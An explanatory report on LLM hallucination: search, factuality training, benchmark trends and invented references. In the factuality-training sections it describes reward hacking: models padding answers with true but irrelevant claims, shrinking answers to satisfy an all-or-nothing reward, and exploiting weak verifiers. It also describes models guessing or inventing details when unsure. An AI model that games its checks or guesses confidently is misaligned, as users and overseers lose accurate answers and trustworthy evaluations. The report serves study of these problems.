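A search result usually gives the model a title and a few lines of text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that hasn't read a paper can still write a detail the paper would plausibly contain, just as it writes a plausible birthday, and put the real link after it. A reader who only checks that the link works will find nothing wrong. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedic pages. This probably explains much of the difference between them.

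Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first reply also reappeared later in the conversation.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue that search also leaves the incentive to guess in place. Suppose search gives a model the right answers to 90 of 100 questions, and the model has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other ten correctly. If it guesses on all ten, it can expect 92 right answers and eight falsehoods. Declining to answer them would avoid the falsehoods but lower its accuracy by two points. They add that search may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

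### Training on preferences

A verifier can also improve the model itself, so that no check is necessary when someone asks a question. An early example is the method that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, applied to biographies and medical answers:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, for example ten short biographies of the same person.
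2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into separate claims.
3. A smaller model checks every claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. The answer's score is the share of claims that the article supports.
4. The program pairs up the answers to each prompt and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.
5. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely.

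For the last step they used direct preference optimization, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β log [new(y₊) / old(y₊)] − β log [new(y₋) / old(y₋)])

y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the other one, "old" and "new" are their probabilities before and after training, and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to its starting value, than the other answer does.

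In biographies of people left out of training, Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B averaged 19.0 correct claims and 6.4 incorrect ones per biography. The version trained for factuality averaged 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect. The share of incorrect claims fell by 58% in biographies and by 40% in medical answers. Human checkers confirmed a large gain in the older Llama 1, where the share of correct facts in biographies rose from 58% to 85%. But the test covered only 59 people, all of them well known and with Wikipedia articles.

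Tian and colleagues also tried the method without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, had a Llama model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. In biographies, 84.6% of Llama 2's claims were then right, compared with 89.5% when Wikipedia supplied the scores. In medical answers, 70.4% were right without Wikipedia and 78.3% with it. Scoring claims by the model's own confidence therefore produced much of the gain, and using Wikipedia added another five to eight points.

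### Rewards for long factual answers

Those pairs came from answers written before training, so they don't include new mistakes that the model makes as it changes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, scored fresh answers throughout training instead. The model first learned to reason in writing before it answered. It then wrote four answers to each question, and a checker extracted the claims and looked them up on Google. The reward for an answer was

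reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the evidence supports. B is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. Because of the extra 1 in T + 1, a single true claim earns 0.50 from the first term and ten true claims earn 0.91, so the model gains something by saying more. The original checker took about two minutes per answer, and the researchers had to cut this to under five seconds to make training practical.

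They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward. The figures are averages over six sets of questions, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
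| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The version with the highest share of supported claims ranked lowest in GPT-4o's judgments. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then giving many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance as well as accuracy mostly prevented this, and accuracy was less than two points lower than when accuracy alone was rewarded.

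Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. An answer earned 1 if nothing in it contradicted the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. In Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped incorrect ones.

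An all-or-nothing reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has a 4% chance of containing no errors, and one with 14 claims has a 23% chance. When the penalty for diverging from the original model was too weak, training produced very short answers that said little. The reward also doesn't penalise an invented detail that no retrieved document mentions, because nothing contradicts it.

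### Satisfying the checker

A verifier used only as a filter has to catch just the errors a model already makes. Training against the verifier raises the probability of whatever passes, much as redrawing without limit would, so the errors it misses can become more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this by comparing the verifier used in training with a reference panel. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger verifier, both sets of scores rose together. Even then, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the requirements the verifier had newly counted as met in medical answers, and 19% to 28% in science.

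Checking the claims in an answer also doesn't detect what the answer leaves out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) therefore rewards answers for covering a list of points written for each question.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared them on the same questions, none substantially improved on the untrained model. One method, FAITH, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, but only because it had learned to give very short answers, averaging 0.6 claims each.

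This is a serious challenge to the published gains, but it doesn't refute them. The reproduction of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method used a tenth of the original training steps and trained only a small add-on to the model. Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the method's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. But the other methods that wrote long answers had similar or higher shares, so the reward may have failed to prevent the padding without causing it. The 23-point gain still lacks independent confirmation, and it was measured with the same kind of automatic checker that supplied the reward.

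### Exact checkers and open questions

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that a program can often judge an answer exactly in mathematics and code, but that nearly everywhere else the verifier only approximates the truth. Its experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model using weakened versions of an exact checker. With one verifier that accepted answers it should have rejected, the model finished every repeat run with a lower true score than a model trained with the exact checker.

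Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a small checking program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. In terms of the filtering example, the kernel catches 100% of the wrong drafts, so a model can try thousands of times without increasing the risk that a wrong proof gets through. If no attempt passes, the system can report that it found no proof, which amounts to declining to answer.

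The kernel checks the proof of the formal statement, though, not whether that statement means what its author intended. If someone wants a theorem about all whole numbers but accidentally adds a condition that no number meets, Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that applies to none of them. Software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A program that sorts 20 test lists correctly may still fail on an empty one.

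A person's birthday can't be worked out from rules, so a verifier for open factual questions depends on finding a source. If it finds none, it can't tell a true claim from a false one. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. When the researchers checked the same longer biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points.

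## Do newer models hallucinate less, and why?

Companies release new models every few months, and they can make them bigger, train them better and add outside checks. If errors become less common as models improve, newer models should do better than older ones on the same hard questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows this comparison. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. The answer, Faulkner County, probably appears in very few texts, so the bound based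 on rare facts is relevant. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

A second model sorts the answers into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then

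net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The error rate is the share of all responses that are wrong. The hallucination rate is higher because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model didn't get right. A model with 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 refusals has an error rate of 10% and a hallucination rate of 50%.

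### From November 2025 to December 2026

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table compares four of those models with the leader in December 2026. Its values for wrong answers and its approximate scores are calculated from published figures, most of them rounded.

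| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the company warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier version. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. It also changed the model that grades the answers.

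Easier questions can't explain the rise from 4.8 to 67, though, because most models score lower on the new version than on the old one. Models also clearly improved on the original questions, where Artificial Analysis later recorded a best net score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Newer training data would explain little of that gain, since fewer than 2% of the original questions were about facts first published in 2025.

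Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get fully right. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered 12% of all questions wrong, out of the 21% it did not get fully right. That gives a hallucination rate of 57%, but because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

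### Knowing more and declining more

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is third at 8%.

The 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) is the share of wrong answers among the questions Carbon did not get right, although Voss describes it as a share of factual questions. Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so at most about 2.3% of all its responses were wrong. It can't have answered more than about 66% correctly, because its net score would then have been among the top three, which all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort levels.

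Fable 5.2 and Carbon therefore avoid errors in different ways. Fable 5.2 answers so many questions correctly that few are left to get wrong. Even if it had answered every question it declined and got them all wrong, its net score would still have been 58. Carbon answers fewer correctly, but it declines or only partly answers between a third and a half of the questions.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 scores higher under the usual penalty of one point per wrong answer. If the penalty were nine points, as in the rule for a 90% confidence threshold, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Carbon at least +24. But the prompt doesn't include the penalty, and Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if the prompt specified a nine-point penalty.

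A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, but about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, excluding partly right ones. For GPT-5, which had three times the hallucination rate, the figure was about 56%. LFM3-1.7B could also give more wrong answers than right ones. If it got 5% of the questions right, a hallucination rate of 8% would mean that it got about 7.6% wrong.

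The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 60 it didn't get right, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, the rate becomes 20 out of 30, or 67%, although the number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

This affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This gives models some credit for declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to do. But suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate to 60%, and its contribution to the index would fall slightly, from 10.04 points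 to 10.00. A penalty on wrong answers as a share of all questions would not lower the score in this case.

### Model size

Jackson and colleagues compared models whose sizes are public and found that larger ones were clearly more accurate, which fits the evidence that a larger model can store more facts. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size alone did not predict the net score. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of similar or larger size.

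A model's release date did not reliably predict its hallucination rate either. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, had a hallucination rate of 51%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) credits this relatively low rate for the model's lead over versions of Kimi K2, which are larger and newer.

The differences were still large in June 2026, when the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) collected figures from the original test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had a rate of 28%. The post argues that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model to always have an answer, but comparing a few models that differ in many ways can't establish that.

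Judging by the same figures, some companies' models became no more willing to decline in that period. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at launch. The rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 36% for Opus 4.8, but it was 48% again for the newer Fable 5. Differences in effort settings could explain some of these changes.

### Invented references

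References are a good test of progress because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, but some other models still invented them.

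This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou, at Stanford University, retested. They repeated each experiment on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of the effect. They called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

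Findings that no longer hold for newer models include invented references and errors in counting letters. Newer models still hallucinate in specialised fields and invent names of software packages, but less often. This is roughly what we would expect from Kalai and Vempala's theorem, since specialised facts are more likely to appear in the training text once or never.

The fall in fake references doesn't show what caused it. A model can stop inventing papers because it has memorized more real ones, or because it lists only those it has high confidence in.

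Fake references have meanwhile become more common in published research. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result because far more researchers now write with language models, many used older or weaker models than the ones that did best in the Stanford test, and the 2025 papers came out before those top models existed.

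### Scale, post-training and search

Search can't explain the progress on AA-Omniscience, because models take the test without it. Newer models must store more facts, recall them better, or both. Scale has probably increased the number of facts they store, given the results for open models. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, one of the two most accurate models when the benchmark launched, has 3 trillion parameters, but outsiders can only estimate the sizes of most leading commercial models. Better training data could also raise accuracy, as could longer reasoning, which helps some models recall facts they fail to produce immediately. Longer reasoning seems to help Fable 5.2 little once effort is already high. Its accuracy was 77% at the third-highest effort setting and 79% at the highest.

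Hallucination rates probably depend more on post-training than on scale. Scale can't explain why a model with 1.7 billion parameters had a rate of 8% and one with 1.6 trillion had a rate of 94%, even allowing for the different questions they were asked. The error rates of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini also support this view, because they were far apart only when the models were free to decline to answer. Several kinds of training can make a model decline more often, and the scores don't show which Google used for Gemini 4.

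A company could settle much of this by publishing three results for each model: the base model's accuracy, the finished model's accuracy when it has to answer every question, and the finished model's accuracy and error rate when it may decline. Comparing the first two would show how post-training affected recall. Comparing the last two would show how many right answers the model gives up to avoid wrong ones.

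Search does help in products that use it. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. These tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, rather than the model, to verify each citation. But they still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support, as models with web search did on HalluHard.

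### What short questions leave out

AA-Omniscience scores don't measure how often a model misleads people in everyday use. The benchmark uses questions chosen to be hard for current models, so ordinary questions should produce fewer errors. But people rarely tell a chatbot that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, and without that instruction a model may guess more. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

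Results also vary between kinds of factual question. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about Monperrus's own life and career. The GPT-5 models invented nothing, although GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience. Neither did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, invent anything, so newer models had no advantage over it on this test.

A short question without a source document can't test for intrinsic errors, where a model contradicts its prompt. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures these errors in summaries. In the July 2026 results Voss cites, the rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from the previous year.

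A model has many more chances to invent details in a long piece of writing, and some tasks almost require it to. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examined autobiographical entries that a model had written in 2025, and repeated the task for the same 60 days with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The newer models received the original instructions and example entries, but the only information about each day was a single quotation. Every entry from both models failed a check against the records of the person's life, as the 2025 entries had. Neither model kept to what it had been told, although a model that has to write a full scene from one quotation can hardly avoid making things up. Different people rated the old and new entries, which weakens the comparison.

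Some newer tests penalise invented details in longer work. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey, in which judges check each finished document against the source files. A document gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.
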